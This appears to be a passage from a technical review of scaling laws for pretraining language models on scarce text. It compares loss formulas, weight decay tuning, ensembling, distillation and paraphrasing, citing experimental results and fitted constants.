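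| Law | Constants | All 20 combinations | Predicting 400 million tokens | Infinite-compute study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass formula | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff's law | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| SoftQ with ρ fixed at 1 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

SoftQ has no more constants than the one-pass formula and does far better on runs left out of the fit, which is good evidence that the size and data terms should not simply be added when text is scarce. The tests cover only scarce text, with 0.07 to 5.6 unique tokens per parameter. SoftQ's fitted floor E is 0.31 nats, far below the 1.35 to 1.90 of the other baselines, and these corpora are probably too small to determine it.

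SoftQ cannot predict a rise in loss, because it has no term for the number of passes and always predicts a lower loss for a larger model. Developers can use it to set a target for a well-tuned run, but not to estimate how much a badly chosen number of passes would raise the loss.

### Masking part of the input

Xu and colleagues developed SoftQ partly to measure the benefit of a training method, masked-input regularization (MIR). MIR was inspired by the random masking in diffusion language models, which had appeared to cope better with repeated text than ordinary models. That advantage disappeared when both kinds of model had strong weight decay, with the ordinary model reaching a loss of 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48 at 257 million parameters. This left open whether masking could help an ordinary model that already had strong weight decay.

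MIR trains the model on each sequence twice, once intact and once with a random share of the input tokens, up to half, replaced by a blank marker. The model predicts the next token in both cases, and the masked version counts 0.4 times as much in the training loss. Masking makes a memorized passage harder to recognize, so the model has to rely more on general patterns. Each training step takes about twice the computation, but inference is unchanged.

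On 100 million tokens of web text, MIR lowered the held-out loss for every model size and each of five random seeds. The average gain was 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and about 0.03 nats at both 664 million and 1.4 billion parameters. On program code, with the settings chosen for web text, the gains ranged from 0.008 to 0.020 nats.

They estimate that MIR lowers the loss as much as having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much unique text would, for corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens. They extrapolated the MIR losses to an infinitely large model, then used SoftQ to calculate how much text such a model would need to match them without MIR. On the same SoftQ curve, the 0.03 nats measured at 100 million tokens correspond to only about 8 percent more text. The corpora differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but much of the larger one probably comes from the extrapolation. The measured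 gain also stopped growing between the two largest models.

The benchmark results add little evidence. MIR raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 45 to 55 percent, but guessing would score about 50 percent. On SciQ, a science test, the score rose from 57.8 to 60.0 percent, with a standard error of about 1.6 points for each score.

### What each law can represent

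| Law | What can raise the predicted loss | Upper limit on the loss | Relation to the one-pass law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace's penalty | More passes, or a larger model | None | Identical when R is 0 |
| Bryant and Liu's law | A larger model | L₀ | Approximate, under three conditions |
| SoftQ | Neither | None | Same additive shape only if ρ equals α |

If ρ equals α, the outer power in SoftQ is 1 and the law becomes E + A/N^α + B/U^(α/(1 + α)). This form still describes the best loss after many passes, so its constants would differ from those of a one-pass fit.

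None of the three can represent double descent, the rise and later fall in loss that Muennighoff's team saw in some small models. In Lovelace's law, the loss has a single minimum and rises indefinitely after it. Bryant and Liu's law has a single best model size. They saw no second descent in their experiments, perhaps because recording the best loss so far hides it, or because their model sizes were too widely spaced. The omission matters little to a developer who stops near the first minimum, but it matters more when fitting the constants, since a few runs in their second descent would make the penalty at moderate pass counts look milder than it is.

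### Repeating only part of a corpus

These laws assume that a run repeats the whole corpus evenly. Real web corpora still contain duplicates after filtering, so a run can repeat some documents many times and see the rest once. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, ICML 2026) studied this case with models of 34 to 344 million parameters. In each run, 90 percent of the training tokens came from documents that appeared once. The other 10 percent came from a separate pool, which varied between runs from a large pool with few copies of each document to a tiny one with thousands.

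The loss was highest at an intermediate number of copies, where it was 1.0 to 4.2 percent above that of a run without repetition, with a median of 3.1 percent. The 34-million-parameter model did worst with about 1,400 copies of a pool of 50,000 tokens, and the 344-million-parameter model with about 155 copies of a pool of 4.5 million. The number of copies that gave the highest loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to model size and hardly changed with training length. That trend cannot continue indefinitely, because it would reach a single copy at around 60 billion parameters.

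Making up a few percent of loss takes a lot of compute. At its worst setting, the largest model only matched a clean run with 67 percent of the compute, effectively wasting 33 percent. Useless copies would have wasted only about 10 percent, so the repeated text raised the loss. The 33 percent is less certain than the existence of the peak, because Chudnovsky and colleagues converted loss into compute with a three-constant curve fitted to only six clean runs.

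They reproduced the peak in linear regression, where they could calculate the loss exactly. The learner sees only some of the features that determine the answer, and the hidden ones act as noise. It trains on many distinct examples plus a few that each appear r times. In r different examples the noise partly cancels, but r copies of one example all carry the same noise. The copies therefore contribute r² times the noise of one example, where r different examples would contribute r times. The expected loss on new examples is

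s × [1 + tr(G⁻¹(C₁ + r²C₂)G⁻¹)], with G = C₁ + rC₂

where s is the variance due to the hidden features, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and C₁ and C₂ summarize the visible features of the distinct and the repeated examples. With few copies, the shared noise has little influence. With very many, the learner fits the repeated examples exactly, further copies change almost nothing, and the loss partly recovers. The damage is greatest when the copies carry real weight but are too numerous to memorize cheaply. The calculation shows that such a peak needs nothing peculiar to language models, although it doesn't prove that the same mechanism is at work in them.

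Lovelace's penalty gives no usable estimate of this damage. The one-constant version, applied to the repeated pool alone, would grow as the square of the number of copies, because the pool shrinks as copies are added, and it would never start to fall. For the 344-million-parameter model at its worst setting, the penalty would be about 270 nats, while the measured loss rose by a few percent.

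## Weight decay, ensembles and the best loss a corpus allows

The gain from reusing a corpus depends on the training recipe as well as on the sizes of the model and the corpus. In experiments so far, the most helpful changes to the recipe have been much stronger weight decay and ensembling, which means averaging the predictions of several trained models.

At every training step, AdamW, the usual training algorithm, multiplies each weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, then adds the update computed from the data. A weight that the updates do not keep adjusting therefore shrinks towards zero. At a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, such a weight takes about 6,900 steps to halve, which is more steps than many runs on a small corpus have. At a weight decay of 3.2, it takes about 220 steps.

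### Tuning weight decay on 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (ICLR 2026), Kim, Kotha, Liang and Hashimoto of Stanford University fixed the corpus and put no limit on compute. They compared recipes by the lowest loss each one approaches as compute grows, instead of by the loss at a given compute budget.

Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of filtered web text, with 4 million held-out tokens to measure the loss. The models had between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters, so the largest was 140 times the compute-optimal size for one pass over that text. They started with a standard recipe that kept weight decay at 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each model size. With this recipe, making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter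 one.

The team then tuned weight decay together with the other two settings. Trying every combination would have taken too much compute, so they started from a good guess and trained the neighbouring configurations, each with one setting a notch higher or lower. They moved to the best neighbour and repeated the process until no neighbour did better. The table shows the final settings. Its last column, calculated from the peak learning rate and the batch size, is the time a weight would take to halve under weight decay alone.

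| Parameters | Best passes at weight decay 0.1 | Best weight decay | Best passes at that weight decay | Halving time, in passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 0.8 | 16 | 0.38 |
| 300 million | 8 | 1.6 | 16 | 0.19 |
| 600 million | 4 | 3.2 | 8 | 0.28 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 3.2 | 8 | 0.28 |

The best weight decay for the two largest models was about 30 times the usual value, and every model could use twice as many passes as before. The loss now fell with each increase in model size. With N in billions of parameters, it followed

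L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The model-size term in one-pass laws shrinks with an exponent of about 0.35. Here the exponent is close to 1, so doubling the model's size roughly halves the remaining gap to the asymptotic loss of 3.43, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model is within about 0.04 nats of it. The team estimates that 3.43 is the best loss a single model can reach on the corpus. The best model under the standard recipe reached 3.75.

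A formula with three fitted constants can closely fit almost any four smoothly falling points, so the nearly perfect fit is weak evidence. As a stronger test, the team trained two more models, with 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters, and the formula predicted their losses to within 0.005 and 0.008 nats. Refitting with different random seeds moved the asymptote by at most 0.02. The team still advises treating the asymptotes as rough estimates.

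Each model size needed its own weight decay and number of passes over the corpus. When the team used the 150-million-parameter model's best weight decay, 0.8, for every size, the loss no longer fell steadily as models grew. When they trained every size for that model's best number of passes, 16, the gains leveled off much sooner. Larger corpora needed less weight decay and more passes, but at a constant number of tokens per parameter, the best weight decay stayed near 0.8 and the best number of passes near 16. The rise in passes with corpus size agrees with the runs in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* and contradicts the Compute-Data law.

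In a run with strong weight decay, the loss also falls more slowly at first than in a run with weak weight decay, then drops quickly near the end and finishes lower. A developer who compared the two runs halfway through would therefore choose the one with the higher final loss.

### When stronger weight decay pays

Strong weight decay raises the loss if the model sees plenty of fresh text, so a developer needs to know when repetition makes strong decay worthwhile. Lovelace and colleagues ran their grid at weight decays of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0 and fitted their penalty law separately to each.

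| Weight decay | Loss floor E | Penalty constant P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.0231 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 0.0129 |
| 1.0 | 2.05 | 0.0071 |
| 3.0 | 2.79 | 0.0008 |

A weight decay of 1.0 reduces the penalty by 70 percent but makes one-pass training worse. For a model of 250 million parameters trained for one pass over 6 billion tokens, the fitted constants give a loss of 2.82 at a weight decay of 0.1 and 2.97 at 1.0.

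On a small corpus, stronger weight decay gives a lower loss after enough passes. In the earlier example of 250 million parameters and 200 million tokens, the predicted loss after four passes is 3.30 at a weight decay of 0.1 and 3.33 at 1.0. After eight passes the two are nearly equal, at 3.21 and 3.20. After sixteen they are 3.41 and 3.18, because the penalty at the weaker setting is almost four times as large.

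A developer with more compute would also change the model size, so Lovelace and colleagues compared weight decays using the best combination of model size and passes for each compute budget. With 250 million unique tokens, they predicted that a weight decay of 1.0 becomes better than 0.1 at about 3.2 × 10^18 operations. They then trained the recommended configurations on both sides of that crossover. The table shows their results, converted from perplexity to nats.

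| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | Configuration at weight decay 0.1 | Loss | Configuration at weight decay 1.0 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10^18 | 350 million parameters, 6 passes | 3.15 | 350 million parameters, 6 passes | 3.13 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 700 million, 5 passes | 3.13 | 550 million, 6 passes | 3.08 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10^19 | 3 billion, 2 passes | 3.14 | 1 billion, 6 passes | 3.01 |
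| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 700 million, 5 passes | 2.92 | 830 million, 4 passes | 2.93 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10^19 | 5 billion, 2 passes | 2.90 | 2.5 billion, 4 passes | 2.81 |

Near the predicted crossover (about 10^19 operations for 500 million tokens), the losses of the two settings differ by 0.02 nats or less. At three times that budget, the stronger setting has a lower loss, by 0.13 and 0.09 nats. With 250 million tokens and a weight decay of 0.1, the last doubling of compute did not lower the loss. The table reports single runs, but repeating two of the configurations changed the loss by about 0.002 nats or less, so the larger gaps are probably real.

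The best weight decay rises with compute, and it rises sooner when text is scarce. On 100 million tokens, a weight decay of 1.0 becomes the best of the four settings at 1.1 × 10^18 operations. On 400 million tokens, this takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations, nearly 13 times as many, and 3.0 never becomes the best within the range the team considered.

These thresholds apply to a recipe with a learning rate of 0.0002, and the effect of weight decay depends on the learning rate. In Lovelace's recipe, a weight decay of 3.0 halves a weight that receives no gradient updates in about 0.4 passes over 200 million tokens, close to the halving times that Kim and colleagues found best. The compute budgets are also similar, since Lovelace's law switches to 3.0 on 200 million tokens at 1.6 × 10^19 operations, and Kim's 1.4-billion-parameter model used about 1.4 × 10^19. Kim's team also found that stronger weight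 decay allows a higher learning rate. Lovelace's team held the rate fixed, which may overstate the harm of strong weight decay in a single pass.

### Averaging several models

A developer with spare compute can also train the same model several times and combine the results. Kim and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the text, then averaged the models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, for each prediction. The loss above the limit fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of models, so most of the gain came from the first few.

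For ensembles of 300-million-parameter models, the loss limit as the number of models grows was 3.34, and an ensemble of three had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Those models were trained with the settings that work best for a single model. Training each one for twice as many passes with half the weight decay lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27, although each model then overfits slightly and does worse alone. The errors from overfitting differ between models, so averaging removes much of them.

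Ensembling works only if the models are trained separately. In an early experiment, the team trained ten models jointly as parts of one larger model, which was only 0.02 nats better than a single model. Averaging the weights of separately trained models, instead of their predictions, brought benchmark scores close to random guessing. The source of the differences between models hardly matters, since changing only the starting weights or only the order of the text gave most of the benefit. The team points to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that would explain these results. According to the theory, when several features of the data can each give the right answer, one model tends to learn only some of them, and separately trained models learn different ones.

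The team expresses the gains in data-equivalent terms, as the amount of text the standard recipe would need to match each loss. They trained the standard recipe on four corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens, fitted a curve to the best losses and read the required corpus off it. The fitted floor is about 1.92 and the exponent on corpus size about 0.235. For the single-model limit this gives

[(3.75 − 1.92)/(3.43 − 1.92)]^(1/0.235) ≈ 2.3

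which agrees with the 2.29 that the team reports. In the table, figures marked "about" come from the same calculation.

| Trained on 200 million tokens | Loss | Text the standard recipe would need, in multiples of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best model | 3.75 | 1 |
| One model of 300 million parameters, tuned weight decay | 3.57 | about 1.6 |
| One model of 1.4 billion, tuned weight decay | about 3.46 | 2.09 |
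| One model, limit of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Eight models of 300 million | 3.32 | about 3.1 |
| Five models of 1.4 billion | about 3.26 | 3.75 |
| Limit of unlimited size and number of models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The gains of 2.09 and 3.75 come from models the team trained, so they are more reliable than the gains of 2.29 and 5.17, which depend on extrapolated limits. The 5.17 figure requires two extrapolations, first in the number of models and then in their size, but the comparison corpus of about a billion tokens is within the range the team measured.

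It is less certain that the advantage holds for larger corpora. All the recipes' data curves have similar exponents (0.23 to 0.24) and similar floors (1.89 to 1.96). If the exponents and floors were exactly equal, each recipe's advantage would be the same multiple at any corpus size. The team calls this analysis preliminary, and it uses only four corpus sizes per recipe.

Scores on three multiple-choice tests of science and common sense improved as the loss fell. The standard 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 54.1 percent, the one with tuned weight decay 60.7 and the ensemble of five 64.4, with standard errors of about 0.7 points. The team chose its recipes by loss and ran no benchmarks until the end, so the scores are a fair test of those recipes.

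Ensembles also seem to help when a developer continues to train an existing model. The team trained Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained once on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. The team counts this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. The comparison favors the ensemble, because its members used a batch size one eighth of that in the 73-billion-token run. The smaller batch alone raised the score for training on the small corpus from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. Stronger weight decay did not help in this setting.

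### Compressing an ensemble into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by distillation, in which a student model learns from the output of trained teacher models. Their teachers, the eight models with a combined loss of 3.32, generated text without a prompt. The researchers then trained a 300-million-parameter student on one part original text to nine parts generated text. The student reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained on the original text alone, and so kept 83 percent of the ensemble's gain. By the same data-equivalent calculation, the standard recipe would need about 2.8 times the corpus to match the student.

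A single teacher also helped. A 300-million-parameter student that learned from one model of its own size, with three parts generated text to one part original, reached a loss of about 3.43, as good as the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained without generated text. The original text was essential. With equal numbers of training tokens, a student trained on a half-and-half mixture reached 3.44, while one trained only on generated text reached 4.07, worse than its teacher's 3.71.

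The students did best at the ordinary weight decay of 0.1, probably because the generated text keeps changing, which makes it harder to memorize than repeated text. Distillation does not save training compute. The ensemble's student processed 33 billion tokens, about 160 times the corpus size, in addition to the compute used to train the eight teachers.

### Why averaging postpones overfitting

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, explain mathematically why ensembles help most late in training. They study random-feature models, which are much simpler than language models. Each passes its input through a fixed random transformation and learns only how to weight the results. The models in an ensemble train on the same examples in the same order, but each has its own random transformation.

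Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors that two of these models make on the same new example. Call the average of e₁² the self term, and the average of the product e₁e₂ the shared term. An ensemble's error is the average of its members' errors. Squaring that average gives m self terms and m(m − 1) shared terms, all divided by m², so

expected loss = shared + (self − shared)/m

The shared term contains the mistakes that every model makes, for example because the corpus lacks some piece of information. The difference between the self and shared terms is the variance between models, and averaging m models divides this variance by m.

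Yang and colleagues analyse a model with exactly as many parameters as training examples. Late in training, the self term grows as the square root of the training time t, while the shared term approaches a constant. The late rise in loss therefore comes entirely from variance between models, which an ensemble can reduce.

This determines when to stop. In one of the cases they analyse, the shared term is still falling towards its limit as 1/√t, so the late loss is approximately

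L = L∞ + S/√t + V√t/m

where L∞ is the limit of the shared term, and S and V are constants. The second term falls with longer training and the third rises. Setting the slope to zero gives the best stopping time, t = Sm/V, so an ensemble of four should train four times as long as a single model. The exact relation depends on how the difficulty of the task is spread across the features. In a second case the best time grows as m^(2/3), and in a third it stays bounded however many models there are.

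The same formula shows how to use more compute when the corpus and model size are fixed. Compute is proportional to the number of models times the training time. In the first case, both should grow as the square root of compute, and the loss above L∞ falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of compute. In the other two cases, the number of models should grow faster than the training time.

The derivation assumes randomly distributed features, noiseless targets, very small training steps and a model size equal to the number of examples. The last condition matters because at any other fixed ratio the variance eventually stops growing. It is also unclear how this condition applies to a language model, whose examples are sequences of related tokens. Yang and colleagues note that a quantitative link would require matching the theory's counts of features and samples to a transformer's parameters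 and tokens.

Their language-model experiments therefore test the general mechanism. They trained transformers without weight decay on 10 to 100 million tokens of FineWeb. On 100 million tokens, they compared an ensemble of four 85-million-parameter models with a single model twice as wide, which has four times the parameters of each. Both used the same training compute over 40 passes, and the ensemble's best loss was 0.16 nats lower. At several other sizes, ensembles of four beat wider or deeper single models by 0.12 to 0.20 nats.

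The gain from averaging m models shrank as 1/m, and the part of the loss that averaging removes grew about tenfold between the first thousand steps and the fortieth pass, as the theory predicts. Ensembles also reached their lowest loss later than single models, but the best number of passes grew only as m^0.27. Four models should therefore train about 1.5 times as long as one, well short of the 2.5 or 4 times that the first two cases imply.

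An ensemble's advantage over a larger single model would probably be smaller with tuned weight decay. *Scaling Theory for SlowRunning*, a closely related study from 2026, finds that more models can do better than one wider model at equal compute when the loss falls and then rises again during training. Strong weight decay removes much of that rise. Under Kim's tuned recipe, an ensemble of four 300-million-parameter models should reach a loss of about 3.40 nats, compared with about 3.47 for a single model of 1.2 billion parameters. The ensemble would also use twice the compute, because its members make twice as many passes over the corpus.

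In these experiments, the best number of passes for an 85-million-parameter model fell from 14 on 10 million tokens to 9 on 100 million, whereas Kim's tuned models did best with more passes on larger corpora. The batch size may explain the difference, as it may in Qin's runs, because one pass over the smallest corpus took only 76 steps.

### A law with terms for overfitting and ensembles

Researchers at Q Labs published a law in autumn 2026 that treats the number of models as a quantity to plan, alongside model size and passes. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, write it as

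L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R)]^β + P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ − [F/(N^ν × U^ε × (1 + R)^ρ)] × (1 − 1/m)^μ

The first three terms are the one-pass law, with repeated tokens counted as much as new ones, and the fourth is Lovelace's overfitting penalty. The last term is the gain from ensembling. It is zero for a single model and approaches the fraction in square brackets as m grows, so that fraction is the most that averaging can achieve for a given model size, corpus and number of passes. If μ is 1, the remaining gain shrinks as 1/m, as it does in both Kim's and Yang's experiments. All the constants and exponents are fitted, and there are more of them than in any other law discussed so far, so fitting them needs a correspondingly large grid of runs.

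The ensembles in this law come from two sources. The first, a snapshot ensemble, averages several saved versions of one model from a single run. During the second half of training, the learning rate rises and falls in cycles of one pass through the corpus, and the researchers save the model each time the rate reaches its lowest point. This adds no training compute, but the developer has to run every saved version to make a prediction. The researchers found that cycling the learning rate worked better than holding it at its peak, and that averaging the snapshots lowered the loss further. They hypothesize that low-loss paths connect the good solutions, so a short cycle can carry the model from one to another.

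In *q0*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) also use snapshot ensembles as part of their method. They argue that a single model stops improving after a few passes, long before a large compute budget runs out, and that the rest of the budget should go into a varied population of models whose combined predictions reach a lower loss. The second source in the Q Labs law is a deep ensemble of full, independent training runs with different random seeds. The team pools the snapshots from all of these runs.

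The law can describe a well-trained model only if the training settings scale with the run. Existing rules for weight decay disagree. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (2024) reports that the best weight decay falls as the corpus grows, while the number of passes over which AdamW averages its past adjustments should stay about the same. This span is proportional to the halving time in the table of Kim's settings, where it varies by only a factor of two while the weight decay varies by a factor of four. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) instead finds that the best span follows a power law in the number of tokens per parameter. Neither rule accounts for the number of passes a run makes.

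Vegesna and colleagues instead measured the best settings. For each combination of model size, corpus size and number of passes, they trained models at several learning rates and weight decays, fitted a quadratic surface to the losses and took its lowest point. They then fitted power laws to these points, which give the best weight decay as a function of N, U and the number of passes. The best weight decay rises steeply with the number of passes and the model size. Under Lovelace's law, the loss starts to rise after enough passes, and raising the weight decay in this way delays that point.

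They tested the rules at 16 times the compute of the runs used to fit them. The rules' settings gave losses within 0.01 nats of the best they could find, whether the extra compute came from a larger model, more text or more passes. Each of the older rules missed the optimum for at least one of these ways of adding compute. This is a strong result for choosing settings, because a developer could tune on small runs and transfer the results to larger ones. It tests the loss formula less directly, and a factor of 16 is small compared with the team's later extrapolation to a corpus of 5 trillion tokens.

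The ensembling term also leaves open whether averaging independent models helps more as the number of passes grows, a question that Yang's theory raises. If variance between models grows late in training, the gain should increase with the number of passes, which requires a negative ρ in this formula. Weight decay that rises with the number of passes could remove that trend by holding the variance down. Snapshots from one run share more of their errors than independent models do, so fitting ρ separately for the two kinds of ensemble would show whether a developer with a fixed corpus should add models mainly to long runs or to short ones.

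## Repeating, paraphrasing or adding other data

Once a model has read its whole corpus, a developer can train it on the same text again, on paraphrases that another model writes, or on text from other sources. In the Compute-Data study, Qin and colleagues compared repetition with paraphrasing. They used the open model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct to write up to 16 versions of each document. They picked the style of each version at random: a question, a mathematical text (or an encyclopedia entry where mathematics did not suit the document), a list of frequently asked questions, or a table. They then trained each model for one pass over the original and paraphrased text together.

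### When paraphrases beat repetition

The study compares the two by their saturation ceilings. The table gives these ceilings at 20 tokens per parameter, calculated from the published constants. The last column is the compute needed to write a paraphrased token divided by the compute needed to train on it.

| Parameters | Ceiling for repetition | Ceiling for paraphrases | Writing cost per token, relative to training |
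|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 13.6 | 35 | 38 |
| 50 million | 11.1 | 18 | 23 |
| 94 million | 8.5 | 8.0 | 12 |
| 190 million | 6.4 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

Paraphrasing is clearly better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters, and clearly worse above about 190 million. Between those sizes the 95 percent intervals overlap, with the crossover near 94 million. The highest paraphrase ceilings are extrapolations, since a model of 30 million parameters would need about 80 paraphrases of each document to reach 90 percent of its ceiling, five times as many as Qin's team wrote.

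Scarcer text favours paraphrasing, and at 5 tokens per parameter the constants move the crossover to about 490 million parameters. Qin and colleagues recommend paraphrasing for models of up to 600 million parameters with fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. Their own intervals do not support this at 600 million parameters, where the intervals overlap at low ratios and repetition is clearly better above about 8 tokens per parameter.

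Setting the two ceilings equal shows that the choice between paraphrasing and repeating a fixed corpus depends mostly on the corpus's size. The law predicts that paraphrasing works better below about 1.2 billion unique tokens for a model of 14 million parameters, or 2.5 billion for one of 600 million, and that repetition works better above those sizes.

### The cost of writing

Qin's comparison leaves out the compute used to write the paraphrases. By the rule that Roberts and colleagues use, the paraphrasing model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads and two for each token it writes, or about four per paraphrased token. Training on that token takes six operations per parameter of the trained model. A 1.7-billion-parameter paraphrasing model therefore uses about 6.8 billion operations to produce each token, while a 50-million-parameter model needs only 0.3 billion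 to train on it.

Paraphrasing takes the most extra compute where the Compute-Data law favours it most. For the 50-million-parameter model with a billion unique tokens, about 25 extra passes add the equivalent of ten corpora of fresh text and take 7.6 × 10^18 operations. Adding as much with paraphrases takes about 14 versions of each document and about 10^20 operations, 13 times the compute. At equal compute, repetition works better for this model.

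Developers can spread the compute needed to generate paraphrases over many training runs by reusing them, or avoid it by downloading existing ones. Using a smaller model to write the paraphrases also reduces the compute. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) finds that using models above 1 billion parameters adds little benefit for most prompts, and that the design of the prompt matters more.

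Paraphrases become more attractive if compute is unlimited. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text and up to 32 paraphrases of each document, written by an 8-billion-parameter model. They tuned both the proportion of paraphrases and the number of passes over the original text. The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, as much as it would have with 1.48 times as much original text, and had nearly stopped improving at 32 paraphrases per document.

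Joining each document and all its paraphrases into one long document raised the gain to 1.64 times. Splitting the document and inserting generated explanations that lead from each part to the next raised it to 1.80. The team attributes much of the advantage of long documents to the model being able to train longer before it overfits.

Writing the 32 paraphrases took about as much compute, by Roberts's rule, as 450 passes of the small model over its corpus. In the earlier study from the same laboratory, averaging eight models of this size gave a gain of about 1.9 times on the same scale with fewer training operations, though an ensemble takes more compute to run. The two methods can be combined, since the gains from paraphrasing persisted in ensembles.

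### Whether paraphrases help larger models

The Compute-Data law implies that paraphrasing stops working at 7 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the largest model in the study. Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model on 76 billion tokens, 32 percent of them paraphrases. Its loss on Paloma, a collection of 16 text sources, was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for the same model trained on fresh text alone. The paraphrases were therefore worth more than the fresh text they replaced, which the law cannot represent because η never exceeds 1.

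This result contradicts the projection less than it seems to. About a third of the average gain came from program code, which the training corpus mostly lacked and which the model that wrote the paraphrases had been trained on. On English web text from C4, the loss was 0.828 with paraphrases and 0.827 without. Qin's team measured loss on documents from the same collection as the training text, where outside knowledge should help less. The best proportion of paraphrases also depends on the corpus. It fell to about 8 percent when Roberts and colleagues replaced their training text with DCLM, a stronger web corpus.

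A pretrained writer brings in knowledge from outside the corpus, so its paraphrases are not derived purely from the corpus. SmolLM2-1.7B had trained on 11 trillion tokens. To limit this effect, Roberts and colleagues ran a second experiment with a corpus of 5 billion tokens and models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a writer of the same size for one pass over the corpus, then taught it to paraphrase with 1,000 examples from a stronger model. They counted the compute used to write the paraphrases as part of the compute budget.

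Models trained only on the original text got worse after about three passes. Models trained on a mixture of original text and paraphrases beat the best of these runs at every model size. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best proportion of paraphrases rose from 13 percent at a compute budget of three passes to 71 percent at 24. Under the paper's compute accounting, the smaller budget covers 2.4 passes over the originals and paraphrases totaling 0.4 times the size of the corpus. The larger one covers 4.7 passes and paraphrases totaling 11.6 times the size of the corpus, so most of the extra compute goes into new paraphrases.

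This is the strongest evidence that paraphrasing helps when the corpus is truly fixed, although the paraphrases contained arithmetic mistakes and invented details. On question answering, repeating the original text worked better than paraphrasing it for budgets of up to six passes. The runs also support adding an explicit repetition penalty to the scaling law. A law with this penalty explained at least 96 percent of the variation in loss, compared with 62 to 87 percent for a law with effective tokens and no penalty.

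### Reading a pass count off the ceiling

Qin and colleagues recommend stopping at 90 percent of the ceiling. R extra passes reach a share 1 − e^(−R/R*) of the ceiling, so reaching 90 percent takes R* × ln 10, or about 2.3R*, extra passes. At that point, another pass adds a tenth as much as a pass over the same amount of fresh text, for any model or corpus. The table gives the total number of passes, including the first, that the published constants imply.

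| Parameters | 5 tokens per parameter | 20 tokens per parameter | 80 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 27.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| 600 million | 17.5 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| 3 billion | 9.5 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| 7 billion | 7.0 | 4.4 | 2.9 |

Qin and colleagues recommend four passes only for models of about 3 billion parameters near 20 tokens per parameter. Their printed constants give nearly six there. The ceiling is

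log R* = 10.93 − 0.42 × log 20 − 0.41 × log(3 × 10^9) = 0.72

so R* is 2.06, and 90 percent of it takes 4.75 extra passes, or 5.75 in all. Rounding in the printed constants could move the total to anywhere between 5.2 and 6.4, but not to four. The constants give four passes at about 9 billion parameters. The choice between four and six barely affects the loss, which the law puts only about 0.01 nats lower after six passes, but six passes take 50 percent more compute.

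The rule is less reliable for small corpora. For 200 million tokens it gives about 50 passes at any model size, but the Stanford team that tuned weight decay on a corpus of that size got the lowest loss after 8 to 16. The law has no overfitting term, which would lower the number of passes.

### Mixing scarce text with plentiful text

Developers often have plenty of general web text but too little of another kind, such as German or mathematics. They can then repeat only the scarce text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 such training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The main experiments mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with English that never repeated, and measured the loss on held-out German.

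The best number of passes over the German text grew with training length and reached 15 to 20. Experiments with French, Swahili, mathematics and quality-filtered web text gave similar patterns. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German in the training stream was 9.5 percent for the smallest model and 1.9 percent for one with 539 million parameters. Both trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so each made about 20 passes over the German text.

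The English text acts as a regularizer, meaning it keeps the model from fitting its training text too closely. Between two readings of a German page, the model takes many training steps on new English text. Memorizing the German page does not help it predict that text, and the updates from these steps probably weaken what it has memorized. The model also learns patterns from the English that carry over to German. A model trained on a single source gets neither benefit, because every pass after the first repeats the whole corpus.

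Sedova and colleagues' law extends Muennighoff's. If D is the total number of training tokens, h the share of scarce text and U the number of unique scarce tokens, the scarce text gets R = hD/U − 1 extra passes. For a given model size, the law is

D_eff = (1 − h)D + τU[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

L = E + B/D_eff^β + γh

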